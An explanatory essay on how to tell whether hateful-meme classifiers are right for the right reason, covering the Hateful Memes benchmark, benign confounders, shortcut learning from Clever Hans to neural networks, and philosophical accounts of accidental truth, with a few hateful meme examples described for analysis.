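# Right for the right reason or right by accident: how to tell in meme classification

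## Memes, image-text classifiers and the Hateful Memes benchmark

An internet meme usually consists of a picture with a short text over it, and the two together can mean something that neither means alone. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which is a compliment over a photograph of roses but an insult over a photograph of a skunk. People see this at once, while a program has to infer the insult from a caption and a photograph that are each harmless on their own.

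Social media companies want programs that can identify offensive memes because far more posts arrive than their staff could inspect. In meme classification, a program receives a meme and returns a label such as "offensive" or "hateful". It may return the right label because it has detected the insult, or because it has used a shortcut, a feature that tends to accompany insults in its training memes. Nobody can tell which from the label alone. To understand how researchers try to find out, readers need to know roughly what these programs compute and which memes are used to test them.

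### What goes in and what comes out

An image-text classifier takes the picture as a grid of pixel values and the caption as a string of text. It returns an estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the meme is hateful, but gives no reason for the estimate. A threshold, commonly 0.5, turns the probability into a label.

Much of the research into the reasons behind such labels uses a model that Li, Yatskar and colleagues (2019), in *VisualBERT*, introduced under that name. It extends BERT, an earlier model that handled only text. The caption first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a vector

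$$e = e_t + e_s + e_p,$$

where $e_t$ stands for the token itself, $e_s$ for the segment of text it belongs to and $e_p$ for its position. For the picture, a separate object detector proposes rectangular regions that probably contain something, such as an animal or a face. Each region becomes a vector too, $f = f_o + f_s + f_p$. Here $f_o$ describes what the region looks like and $f_s$ marks the vector as coming from an image. The term $f_p$ matters only where the data already specify which word goes with which region, and memes come with no such information.

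Both sets of vectors then pass as one sequence through a Transformer with twelve layers. In each layer, self-attention recomputes every vector as a weighted mixture of all the others, with weights that depend on the vectors. From the first layer on, the vector for "smell" can therefore include information from the region with the skunk, and vice versa. This early mixing seems to help. When Li and colleagues built a variant that combined the picture and text only at the end, it scored 68.2% at answering questions about images, against 70.8% for the full model, though they found no significant difference at matching phrases to regions.

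VisualBERT is pretrained on about 100,000 photographs with five captions each. It learns to predict missing words in a caption from the remaining words and the picture, and to predict whether a second caption describes the same picture or comes from a random one. For memes, Kiela and colleagues added a small two-layer network on top and then trained all 112 million parameters on labeled memes. The small network converts a single vector $h$ from the top of the stack into the probability. All the information that determines the label must therefore pass through $h$, a list of 768 numbers without human-readable names.

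A vision-language model (VLM) takes the same inputs but outputs text. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) explains that the model's final layer converts its last internal state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the token it then generates, "benign" or "hateful", is the label. A VLM can generate more text after the label. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) asked four VLMs for a classification and, on the next line, a brief justification. Other researchers ask for the explanation first.

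*Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes* (Hee, Chong and Lee, 2023) provides human-written reasons for comparison. Four native speakers of English explained 3,228 hateful memes in a fixed pattern, with a verb, the group under attack and what the meme implies about that group. The average reason is about fourteen words long. Unlike VisualBERT, a VLM can produce sentences of this kind, but they may not describe what its label depended on.

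### Counting right and wrong labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their four VLMs on 500 memes, half of them hateful. For GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, working from instructions without examples, the published rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Model answers "hateful" | Model answers "not hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| Meme is hateful | 128 | 122 |
| Meme is not hateful | 57 | 193 |

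Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, here (128 + 193) / 500, or 64%. Precision is the share of the model's "hateful" labels that are right: 128 out of 185, or 69%. Recall is the share of the hateful memes that the model catches, 128 out of 250, or 51%. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

which comes to 0.59 in this case. The formula punishes imbalance, so a model cannot get a high F1 by doing well on only one of the two. One can compute F1 for the harmless memes in the same way (0.68), and the plain average over both classes is the macro-F1 that many papers report.

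Accuracy alone can hide a lot. Qwen2-7B, an open model in the same test, reached a precision of 70% with a recall of 34%. When it called a meme hateful it was usually right, and it let two thirds of the hateful memes through. (Two of the eight rows in the published results, one for LLaVA-7B and one for Claude 3 Haiku, fit no complete table of 250 hateful and 250 harmless memes. That could happen if those models sometimes gave no usable label, and it is a reason not to lean on their exact figures.)

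Many papers also report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As *Vilio* (2020) explains, it measures only how well a model ranks memes by hatefulness, regardless of the exact probabilities it assigns. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hateful meme gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Koushik, Treharne and colleagues (2026) leave it out of their results in *TRACE*, partly because a platform has to decide at one threshold, while the AUROC averages over all of them.

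### How the benchmark came about

Most work on the subject uses the Hateful Memes dataset, which Kiela and colleagues built at Facebook AI. It holds 10,000 memes: 8,500 for training, 500 for development and 1,000 for testing. They began with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States, containing 162,000 distinct memes. Annotators then removed memes that were not in English, memes that broke other rules (on nudity, for instance) and memes with slurs, since a slur makes a meme hateful through its text alone. That left about 46,000 candidates. For each, annotators searched Getty Images for a photograph that could replace the original picture without changing the meme's meaning. They rebuilt the meme around the new photograph, or discarded the meme if they found none. The process took an average of 27 minutes for each meme in the final dataset.

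Rebuilding the memes solved a licensing problem and gave the researchers a clean transcript of every caption. It also made the memes somewhat artificial, so a benchmark score measures performance on tidier memes than those found online. *Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) tested models trained on the Facebook data on memes collected from Pinterest. A program had to read the Pinterest captions off the images, and its errors lowered the performance of multimodal models. Many of the Pinterest memes also looked quite different from the Facebook ones, for example screenshots of conversations or text on a plain background.

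The dataset defines hate as a direct or indirect attack on people for characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, sex, sexual orientation or disability. Attacks include violent or dehumanizing speech, statements of inferiority, calls for exclusion and mockery of hate crimes. By this definition, the skunk meme is mean but not hateful. Attacks on terrorist groups don't count as hate, nor do attacks on celebrities unless they concern a protected characteristic. Even with a written definition and four hours of training, raters agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and people dispute where the line should be.

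In the last step, the annotators tried to make benign confounders for each hateful meme by replacing only the picture, or only the text, with the smallest change that made the meme harmless. In the skunk example, one could swap the skunk for roses, or keep the skunk and write "skunks have a very particular smell". Kiela and colleagues worried that a model would otherwise rely on accidental regularities, such as the frequency of the words "black" and "white" in hateful memes. With confounders in the data, the same caption occurs in a hateful meme and in a harmless one. For example, "dishwasher", which hateful memes use to demean women, is among the ten most frequent words both in the memes that need picture and text together to be hateful and in the harmless memes that share their captions.

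The search for confounders also sorted the memes into types. A meme was multimodal hate if annotators found a harmless replacement for the picture and another for the text. It was unimodal hate if the text or the picture was hateful by itself, and almost all unimodal hate was in the text. Half of the test set is hateful, with 40% multimodal hate and 10% unimodal hate. The rest consists of confounders with a new picture (20%), confounders with a new text (20%) and randomly picked harmless memes (10%).

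Solving this task completely requires a multimodal system, as Kiela and colleagues conclude, but a system could score about 80% without using the image. A rule that labels a meme hateful whenever its caption would be hateful over some picture would get the multimodal hate right, and nearly all of the unimodal hate. It would also get the random memes right, and the text confounders, because their new captions are innocent. Nearly all its errors would be on the 20% of memes with a new picture.

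No text-only model of 2020 came close to that, but the captions did contain some hints. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (Das, Wahi and Li, 2020) reports that most of the hateful memes had been made benign with a caption that simply describes the picture, and that most of the multimodal baselines gave more weight to the text than to the image. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (Lippe, Holla and colleagues, 2020) reports that it helped to repeat the contrasting examples more often during training, so that a model would have to use both the text and the image.

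### Scores in 2020 and since

Facebook's 2020 competition drew 3,173 participants. Velioglu and Rose (2020), in *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches*, combined several VisualBERT models and came third. Methods have changed a good deal since then. *MemeTAG* (2026) and TRACE (2026) both train comparatively small classifiers, and TRACE uses captions that a VLM writes for each meme. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM with seven billion parameters, using a method called ProKDA.

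| System | Source | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only, 2020 | Kiela and colleagues | 52.7% | 0.537 |
| Text only (BERT), 2020 | Kiela and colleagues | 62.8% | 0.690 |
| VisualBERT, 2020 | Kiela and colleagues | 69.5% | 0.754 |
| Combined VisualBERT models, 2020 | Velioglu and Rose | 76.5% | 0.811 |
| MemeTAG, 2026 | *MemeTAG* | 74.1% | 0.822 |
| TRACE, 2026 | Koushik and colleagues | 80.7% | – |
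| ProKDA, 2026 | Xu and colleagues | 83.5% | – |
| Trained annotators, 2020 | Kiela and colleagues | 84.7% | – |

The rows are not strictly comparable. According to *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* (2020), the two phases of the competition used different test sets, and about 10% of the labels changed between them. Still, the fifteen-point gap between VisualBERT and human annotators in 2020 has mostly closed. With 1,000 test memes, an accuracy near 84% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is as large as the gap between ProKDA and the annotators. The annotators' accuracy also varied between 83% and 87% from batch to batch. ProKDA is only a few points above the highest accuracy the caption-only rule could reach in principle.

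ProKDA, which has the best score in the table, is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 63.4% without any special training. Training on labels alone raised this to 75.6%, while training the model to write an explanation before the label raised it only to 72.0%. *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found that earlier explain-first methods did worse than plain training on labels, and introduced a version that did better. Xu and colleagues separate the two tasks. The model first learns background knowledge about each training meme, which GPT-4o assembles from Wikipedia and the known label. It then trains on labels alone, which brings it to 81.9%, and finally gets extra training on the memes about which it is least confident. In the test it answers only yes or no, without giving a written reason.

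Most of the evidence on why classifiers give the labels they do comes from weaker systems than these. The central study, *Seeing Through VisualBERT* (2024), by Bandyopadhyay, Hasanuzzaman and Ekbal, examines a model from 2019. Chowdhury and colleagues read one by one the justifications given by LLaVA-7B, Qwen2-7B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. These VLMs are all small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the best reached an F1 of 0.62 on hateful memes. Xu and colleagues left closed commercial models out of their comparison because safety filters may block answers about very harmful memes. Koushik and colleagues included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 74.1% with no training on the task. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may not share the faults found in VisualBERT or LLaVA-7B.

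## What it means to be right for the right reason, or by accident

A benchmark score counts every correct label equally, whatever produced it. Whether a label deserves that credit depends on how the classifier's decision factors match up with the meme's offending factor. The offending factor is whatever makes the meme offensive, which may be something in its picture or caption, the combination of the two, or something they allude to. The decision factors are the things on which the classifier's output causally depends.

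A classifier is right for the right reason about an offensive meme if it meets three conditions:

1. The label is correct.
2. Removing the offending factor, with the rest of the meme left as it is, would change the label.
3. Changing things that have no bearing on the offence would not change the label.

A classifier is right by accident if its label is correct but doesn't depend on the offending factor. Some cases are mixed. Suppose a classifier labels the skunk meme offensive only when the lettering is white. The label isn't an accident, because the insult helps determine it, but the classifier would miss the same insult in yellow letters. It therefore meets the first two conditions but fails the third.

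Wrong labels can also have better or worse reasons behind them, which gives four combinations for an offensive meme:

| | Output depends on the offending factor | Output does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Label "offensive" | Right for the right reason | Right by accident |
| Label "not offensive" | The insult counted, but too little | The insult did not count at all |

The lower left cell makes sense because the classifier derives each label from a probability. Say it gives the skunk meme a 0.45 probability of being offensive, and 0.10 once roses replace the skunk. With a threshold of 0.5, both memes get the label "not offensive", which is wrong for the skunk meme. But the skunk raised the probability by 0.35, so a threshold between 0.10 and 0.45 would label both memes correctly. If the probability were 0.10 for both, no threshold could separate them.

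When a model labels a harmless meme "offensive", something other than offensive content must have produced the label. *Seeing Through VisualBERT* attributes one such error to the mere presence of the name "Mohammed".

### A text-only classifier and three memes

The skunk meme can stand in for a hateful one, as it does in the original paper on the benchmark. Its image confounder is the version with a new picture, and its text confounder is the version with a new caption. Lippe and colleagues swap these two names. A classifier that receives only the caption might learn to treat this particular compliment as an insult.

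| Meme | Picture | Caption | Correct label | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Skunk | "love the way you smell today" | Offensive | Offensive |
| Image confounder | Roses | "love the way you smell today" | Not offensive | Offensive |
| Text confounder | Skunk | "skunks have a very particular smell" | Not offensive | Not offensive |

The classifier gets two of the three right, including the original. But it gets the original right by accident, because it gives the same label to the same caption over roses.

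Replacing the caption also removes the insult, and it does change the label, so a tester who tried only that would wrongly conclude that the classifier had met the second condition. That condition covers every small change that would make the meme harmless. When the offence lies in a combination, there are at least two such changes, and the label has to change under each.

A text-only classifier that labeled the compliment harmless would do no better, since it would get both confounders right and the original wrong, again two out of three. The original and its image confounder share a caption but have opposite labels, so any classifier that reads only the caption gets exactly one of them right. It can also get the text confounder wrong. For another meme, with the caption "look how many people love you" over a tumbleweed, Kiela and colleagues suggest the text confounder "look how many people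 hate you". A classifier that labels a caption hateful only if it contains the word "hate" would get both that confounder and the original wrong. It would get only the image confounder right, and it would have given the same caption the same label over a tumbleweed.

*Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) describes benign confounders as a penalty on models that take shortcuts through a single modality. The confounders do lower such a model's total score, but the model loses the point on the roses meme and still gets full credit for labeling the skunk meme correctly by accident.

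Correct labels on all three memes wouldn't show that a classifier is right for the right reason either. A classifier that raises its offensiveness score for compliments about smell and lowers it for flowers would get all three right without connecting the compliment to the skunk. It would also call the meme offensive if the same caption appeared over a loaf of fresh bread. One pair of confounders tests only two of the many changes that would make the meme harmless.

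### Shortcuts, from Clever Hans to neural networks

The text-only classifier uses a shortcut, because the compliment often appears with the label in its training data but doesn't make the label true. The best-known example of a shortcut is Hans, a horse that in the early 1900s appeared to count, read and do arithmetic, giving his answers by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, published in German in 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes alternating trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. When Hans had to tap a number shown on a card, he was right in 98% of the 42 trials where the questioner knew the number and in 8% of the 49 trials where nobody did.

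Large blinders then showed that Hans relied on sight. He was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he certainly could not. Questioners bent forward slightly after posing a problem, which started Hans tapping, and unintentionally jerked their heads up at the correct tap, which stopped him. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. The answer depended on the questioner's movements rather than the arithmetic, so Hans's correct sums had been accidents in the sense defined above, even though they were common.

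Pfungst also found that a test can easily mislead when it only partly removes a factor. An earlier set of blinders was too small, and in about a third of the trials that used them he couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 72% of these uncertain trials. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as the horse's owner did, would have concluded that Hans didn't need visual signs.

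In machine learning, *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) defines a model as right for the right reasons if the rules it has learned generalize well and agree with what experts know about the problem. This definition applies to a whole model, whereas the three conditions above apply to a single label.

Their clearest experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They put a small gray square in a corner of each image. In the training images its shade gave away the digit (the shade was 255 − 25*y* for the digit *y*), and in the test images the shade was random. A network that reached 96% on ordinary test digits now reached 99.6% in training and only 55% in the test. Ross and colleagues then trained the network to minimize

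$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \; + \; \underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} \; + \; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability that image $n$ shows digit $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the true digit and 0 for the others. A person sets $A_{nd}$ to 1 if pixel $d$ of image $n$ should be irrelevant. The derivative measures how much the output changes when that pixel changes slightly, so the middle term penalizes the network when its output depends on pixels marked as irrelevant. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small. With the gray squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary digits.

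The method needs someone who already knows which inputs are irrelevant, and this is harder to determine for memes than for digits. Every part of the skunk and every word of the compliment is relevant to the insult. The text-only classifier goes wrong because it uses the caption without the picture, and since the caption is relevant, a penalty on irrelevant inputs wouldn't catch the error.

The same paper contains something like the mixed case. It used a set of toy images that two rules sort equally well. As the penalty grew, the network moved from one rule to the other, and it used both over a wide range of intermediate penalties.

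Two years later, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) described an image classifier of an older type that recognized horses much as Hans did sums. It was trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source, which nobody had noticed, and the classifier relied on it. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures lowered the classifier's score for "horse" considerably. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed its label from "car" to "horse". When the tag was removed, the output of a neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had tuned on the same photographs hardly changed.

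Both models sometimes relied on irrelevant features. The older classifier recognized some horses by the horse and rider, but others by the wooden hurdles of a riding course. The neural network did well on horses, but it recognized some airplanes partly by the strips that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. A model can therefore be right for the right reason about one picture and right by accident about the next, which is why the definition applies to single labels.

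*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gathers many such cases and sorts decision rules by which data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others work on the training data but fail on new data of the same kind. A shortcut works on both but fails on data of a different kind, where the intended rule still works. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. It could use shape or size, or it could use position, because stars in the training images are always at the top right or bottom left and moons are always in the other two corners. The network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere.

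Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its failure on other data. For a single meme, a better definition is a feature that accompanies the offence but isn't what makes the meme offensive, since failure on other data is only how people usually discover the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues also adapt a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1903 for the study of animals. In their version, researchers should never credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains the result. This is a sensible default for meme classifiers, but it only puts the burden of proof on those who claim the model has the ability, and can't show that a given label came from a shortcut.

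### Errors that cancel, and lucky guesses

A correct label can also result from two mistakes. The Hateful Memes dataset does not count attacks on terrorist groups as hateful. Suppose a meme attacks a religious group, and a classifier mistakes that group for a terrorist organization but also fails to apply the exemption. It labels the meme "hateful", which is correct. If its developers trained it to apply the exemption and changed nothing else, it would get this meme wrong, and its score would drop even though the model had improved.

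A crude test can miss this sort of accident. Deleting the attack altogether changes the label, as it should. The narrower change of replacing the religious group with a real terrorist organization exposes the problem, because the label stays "hateful" although the meme is no longer hateful under the dataset's rules.

When a guess is lucky, nothing in the meme explains why the label is right. Hans had a favorite number, 3, which made up a sixth of his wrong answers to Pfungst, so Pfungst gave him little credit when 3 was correct. Similarly, a program that calls every meme hateful is right on about half of a balanced test set. Running the test again can help distinguish guesses from shortcuts. A VLM that is guessing and picks its words partly at random may label the same meme differently on a second run, while a shortcut gives the same label each time and keeps raising the score for as long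 as the correlation lasts.

### Robustness, calibration and plausibility

Three other virtues of classifiers are easy to confuse with having the right reason. One is robustness, which means that a classifier keeps its label when someone blurs the picture or moves the caption. Robustness satisfies part of the third condition and none of the second. The program that calls everything hateful is perfectly robust. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a model can be too stable and ignore nearly all the features that people would use. A text-only classifier is too stable in this way, because it gives a caption the same label over a skunk as over roses.

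A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often memes are hateful, so that about 80% of the memes it scores at 0.8 are hateful. If a harmless word occurs in 100 memes, 80 of them hateful, a classifier that assigns 0.8 to any meme with that word and uses no other information is perfectly calibrated on these memes, but it labels the 80 hateful ones correctly only by accident.

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reports what the decision depended on. Hans's admirers had many plausible explanations. Sometimes he began to lift his hoof for one tap too many and then drew it back, and it looked as if he had caught his own mistake. Pfungst showed that this happened when the questioner's head moved a fraction of a second late. Hans also tapped faster when the number was large, which many people took for a sign of intelligence. But his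 owner bent further forward for large numbers, and Hans tapped faster the further the questioner bent.

### Accidental truth in philosophy

Philosophers have long discussed beliefs that are true by accident. Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) describes a man, Smith, who has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief was true and he had good grounds for it, but hardly anyone would say that he knew. A text-only classifier can be in a similar position. The caption may be decent evidence of an insult, given the training data, and the meme may really be insulting, but the classifier labels it without seeing the skunk that makes it insulting.

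One response to such cases is to add a condition about what would have happened otherwise. Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), required that the person would not hold the belief if it were false, which philosophers call sensitivity. Ernest Sosa, in *How to Defeat Opposition to Moore* (1999), preferred safety, which requires that the person would hold the belief only if it were true. Philosophers often explain safety by saying that the belief could not easily have been false. The text-only label on the skunk meme fails both tests, because the picture could easily have been of roses instead.

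Safety and sensitivity differ when a shortcut is very reliable. If practically every meme with a certain word is hateful, a label based on the word is safe. But it isn't sensitive, because a non-hateful meme with the word, however rare, would get the same label. The second condition in the definition requires sensitivity. Someone who cares only about the memes that people are likely to post could reasonably prefer safety, and would then count fewer correct labels as accidents.

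Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) adds a further distinction. A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without that being the reason why they did it. The same goes for beliefs. A juror may have heard conclusive fingerprint evidence and still believe the defendant guilty because of his face. The belief is correct and the juror has a good reason for it, but it isn't based on that reason. In VisualBERT, the skunk may likewise leave traces in the vector $h$ without affecting the probability. Evidence that the model contains information about the skunk therefore doesn't show that its label depended on the skunk. (None of this requires a classifier to have beliefs. The comparison only concerns how an output relates to what makes it correct.)

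### Hard cases for the definition

Some memes are offensive twice over. Suppose the caption demeans a group and the picture is a demeaning caricature of the same group, so that each would be hateful without the other. Removing either one leaves the meme hateful, and a good classifier shouldn't change its label. But a classifier that uses an unrelated shortcut wouldn't change its label either. To tell them apart, one has to remove both factors together as well as one at a time:

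| What remains in the meme | Correct label | Uses either factor | Uses only the caption | Uses a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful |
| Caption only | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful |
| Picture only | Hateful | Hateful | Not hateful | Hateful |
| Neither | Not hateful | Not hateful | Not hateful | Hateful |

If a meme's caption and picture are each hateful on their own, a classifier that uses only the caption is right for a right reason, although it misses the other reason, the picture. The Hateful Memes dataset's unimodal hate category allows for such memes. Replacing only the picture or only the caption can't make them harmless, so they can't have benign confounders, and the benchmark can't test which part a classifier used for these memes.

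A shortcut may also hold without exception in the available data. Geirhos and colleagues say that testing on data of the same kind then can't distinguish it from the intended rule, and Ross and colleagues warn that validation images with the same flaw as the training images may fail to expose it. The label is still right by accident under the definition, because the definition covers altered memes, which people can make. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, could paste a source tag onto a picture of a Ferrari instead of having to find a picture that already had one.

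A shortcut that never fails may be harmless as long as the circumstances that produced the data don't change. Ross and colleagues recall a model for pneumonia patients that learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of readmission to hospital. This was true in the data because patients with asthma had received better care. A hospital that gave them less care because of the prediction would have removed what made it true. Similarly, a platform that removes memes because of a telltale word gives people a reason to drop the word and keep the insult. This problem doesn't arise when a feature can't be separated from the offence even in an altered meme, as with a slur, which is itself the offence.

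A reason can also be right but too general. *Seeing Through VisualBERT* uses a list of 18 concepts that includes "racism", "nazism" and "holocaust", but not antisemitism. If "racism" is a decision factor for an antisemitic meme, it seems fair to accept it, because the label is only "offensive" and any racist meme deserves that label. Not every meme that fits "holocaust" does, because that topic covers memorials and history lessons as well as mockery of the victims. So a general reason is good enough for a label if everything that fits the reason deserves the label. It may still be too vague for other purposes, such as telling the person who posted the meme what was wrong with it.

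The definition fits least well when a classifier correctly answers "not offensive", because there is no offending factor to remove. One can reverse the second condition and ask whether adding an offending factor would change the label. For the roses meme, that means replacing the roses with the skunk. A text-only classifier that calls both memes harmless is right about the roses by accident. But there are countless ways to make a harmless meme offensive, and a classifier may respond to some and miss others, so this test can only partly show that a correct "not offensive" was right for the right reason.

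A classifier can also use shortcuts to recognize harmless memes. Das and colleagues noticed descriptive captions in the text confounders, and a classifier could learn that such captions are harmless. It would then label those confounders correctly without checking for an insult. But it would also label a meme harmless if the caption described the picture accurately in demeaning terms.

Adding a concept for harmlessness doesn't help much either. The annotators for *Seeing Through VisualBERT* could see the training labels and were told to mark the non-offensive memes as "funny". This made "funny" by far the most frequent concept, with 3,000 memes. A meme can be funny and hateful at once, so humor can't be what makes a meme harmless. If "funny" is a decision factor in a correct "not offensive" classification, it may be little more than a restatement of the label.

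## What makes a meme offensive

Nobody can call a classifier's reason right without some account of what the right reasons are. For the skunk meme that is easy enough. Most hateful memes leave more for the viewer to fill in, though, and people who agree that a meme is hateful don't always agree on why. It is also easy to run together three different questions about causes:

| Question | How to find out |
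|---|---|
| What makes the meme offensive? | Change the meme and ask whether it still meets the definition of the label |
| What led the annotators to label it offensive? | Change the meme and have them label it again |
| What led the classifier to its output? | Change the meme and run the classifier again |

A classifier is right for the right reason when what led to its output is also what makes the meme offensive, regardless of the annotators' reasons for their labels. Suppose some annotators treat every mention of a certain religion as an attack on it. A classifier trained on their labels will probably learn to do the same, and its outputs will count as correct on a test set labeled by the same people. When it correctly labels a real attack on that religion, it is still right by accident, even though it used the same criterion as the annotators.

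The labels in the Hateful Memes dataset came without reasons. Kiela and colleagues had raters mark each meme as definitely hateful, definitely not hateful or unsure, and usually followed the majority. Experts settled severe disagreements, and the team discarded a meme if the experts disagreed too. Other people later wrote the reasons that now exist for these memes.

### The target, the attack and the background knowledge

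The definition of the label determines what can count as an offending factor. Rudeness may be enough for "offensive" but not for "hateful". For *AHA-Memes* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled 5,000 Arabic memes, and an insult without a protected target counted as not hateful.

*Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) separates tone from content in 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset. Half of these memes were neither rude in tone nor intolerant in content, 31% were both, 13% were only rude and 6% were only intolerant. A classifier that detected only rudeness would be right about intolerance for 81% of the memes. Rudeness is a shortcut if the label means "intolerant", but it is the offending factor itself if the label means "rude".

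The offense in a hateful meme usually involves a target group, an attack on it, and background knowledge that connects both to what the viewer sees. In an example from Hee and colleagues, the picture shows Anne Frank, the Jewish girl who kept a diary while hiding from the Nazis, and the caption asks whether someone is using the oven, because the writer smells gas. The target is Jews and the attack is a joke about their murder, but the caption doesn't mention Jews and, on its own, could be about cooking. To understand the attack, a viewer has to recognize the girl and know how the Nazis murdered Jews and disposed of the bodies.

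If the picture showed an unknown girl, the caption about the smell of gas would be a remark about a gas leak. If the picture stayed the same and the caption read "born in Frankfurt in 1929", it would be a plain fact. Either change removes the offence, although neither the girl nor the smell of gas is offensive alone. They are offensive together because of history that isn't in the meme, so a tester can only change the parts that allude to it.

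A classifier without this history can still label the meme correctly. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* that the same historical events and public figures recur in the training and test memes of such datasets, so a model can score well by memorizing them. It might learn, for instance, that Anne Frank's face tends to go with the label "hateful". Saha and colleagues built a test collection meant to avoid such references. In one item, the caption "look like a million bucks" appears over a machine with $100 bills coming out, and the harm is counterfeiting. Even here, viewers need to know that printing your own money is illegal, and some would see only a pun.

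*Findings of the WOAH 5 Shared Task on Fine Grained Hateful Memes* (Mathias, Nie and colleagues, 2021) describes labels for the target and the attack in the hateful memes in the Facebook data. Professional moderators chose among five protected categories (religion, race, sex, nationality and disability) and seven types of attack, such as dehumanizing a group, mocking it or calling for its exclusion. A meme could receive several labels of each kind. The moderators did not record the background knowledge a viewer needs.

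### Written reasons in HatReD

HatReD, Hee and colleagues' dataset of written reasons, adds some of that knowledge. For each meme, an annotator saw the protected category and attack type that the moderators had chosen, and names that a Google image-search tool associated with the picture. For the Anne Frank meme, these included "Anne Frank", but also "Madame Tussauds", "Berlin" and "Wax sculpture". Annotators could look up unfamiliar names on Wikipedia and slurs in an online database. They then wrote a reason meant to cover every attack the meme implied. The usual pattern was verb, group and implication, but for slurs they could use a pattern beginning with "use of derogatory terms against".

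The four annotators did four trial rounds of 20 memes each. After every round they rated one another's reasons and discussed the poor ones. Later they rated the finished reasons for 1,200 memes from 1 to 5, averaging 4.97 for fluency and 4.81 for relevance. For 81% of the reasons, all three raters gave the same relevance score. In a separate comparison, evaluators saw human and machine-written reasons in shuffled order and gave the human ones an average of 4.35 for relevance. The two relevance averages come from different samples and may not be comparable, but the higher one comes from raters who had learned to write such reasons together.

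The finished dataset contains 3,304 reasons, slightly more than one per meme. A meme has more than one reason only if it attacks more than one group. The dataset covers 54 target groups, 34 of which are nationalities.

The annotators already knew that each meme was hateful, whom it attacked and how, so their reasons are judgments about what makes the meme hateful rather than records of what led the original raters to the label. The high ratings show that the reasons fit the memes, but different reasons might have fitted just as well.

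### Presupposed context and false claims

*Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) proposes a general account of what the reasons have in common. It argues that hateful memes combine a presupposed context, meaning an assumption about who is good and who is bad, with false claims. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Hate speech does more than express anger or contempt. It presupposes that such feelings toward a group are appropriate. (This comes from the philosopher Teresa Marques.)
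2. Hateful memes mostly express malicious or ideological hate, which rests on vague or false reasoning. (The paper takes this view of hate from the philosopher Íngrid Vendrell Ferran.)
3. Hateful memes therefore tend to make false claims, either by misdescribing the picture or by promoting a stereotype.

The main example puts the caption "good guy police officer, capturing them young" over a picture of a white officer shaking hands with a Black child. The caption casts the officer as good and the child as bad. It also misdescribes a friendly handshake as a capture and suggests that Black children are born criminals. The paper says the same caption may express a legitimate view about policing when the word "capturing" accurately describes the picture. A meme that describes a volcanic eruption as "baked potatoes" makes a false claim but doesn't cast anyone as bad, so it is only dark humor.

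If one accepts these verdicts, they show that neither feature is always enough by itself, but not that every hateful meme has both. A meme might show a photograph of an immigrant family at a railway station with the caption "Go home". The caption is a command, so it can't be false, and it doesn't misdescribe the picture. But the Facebook definition counts calls for exclusion as hateful, so the meme would be hateful if it targets the family as immigrants.

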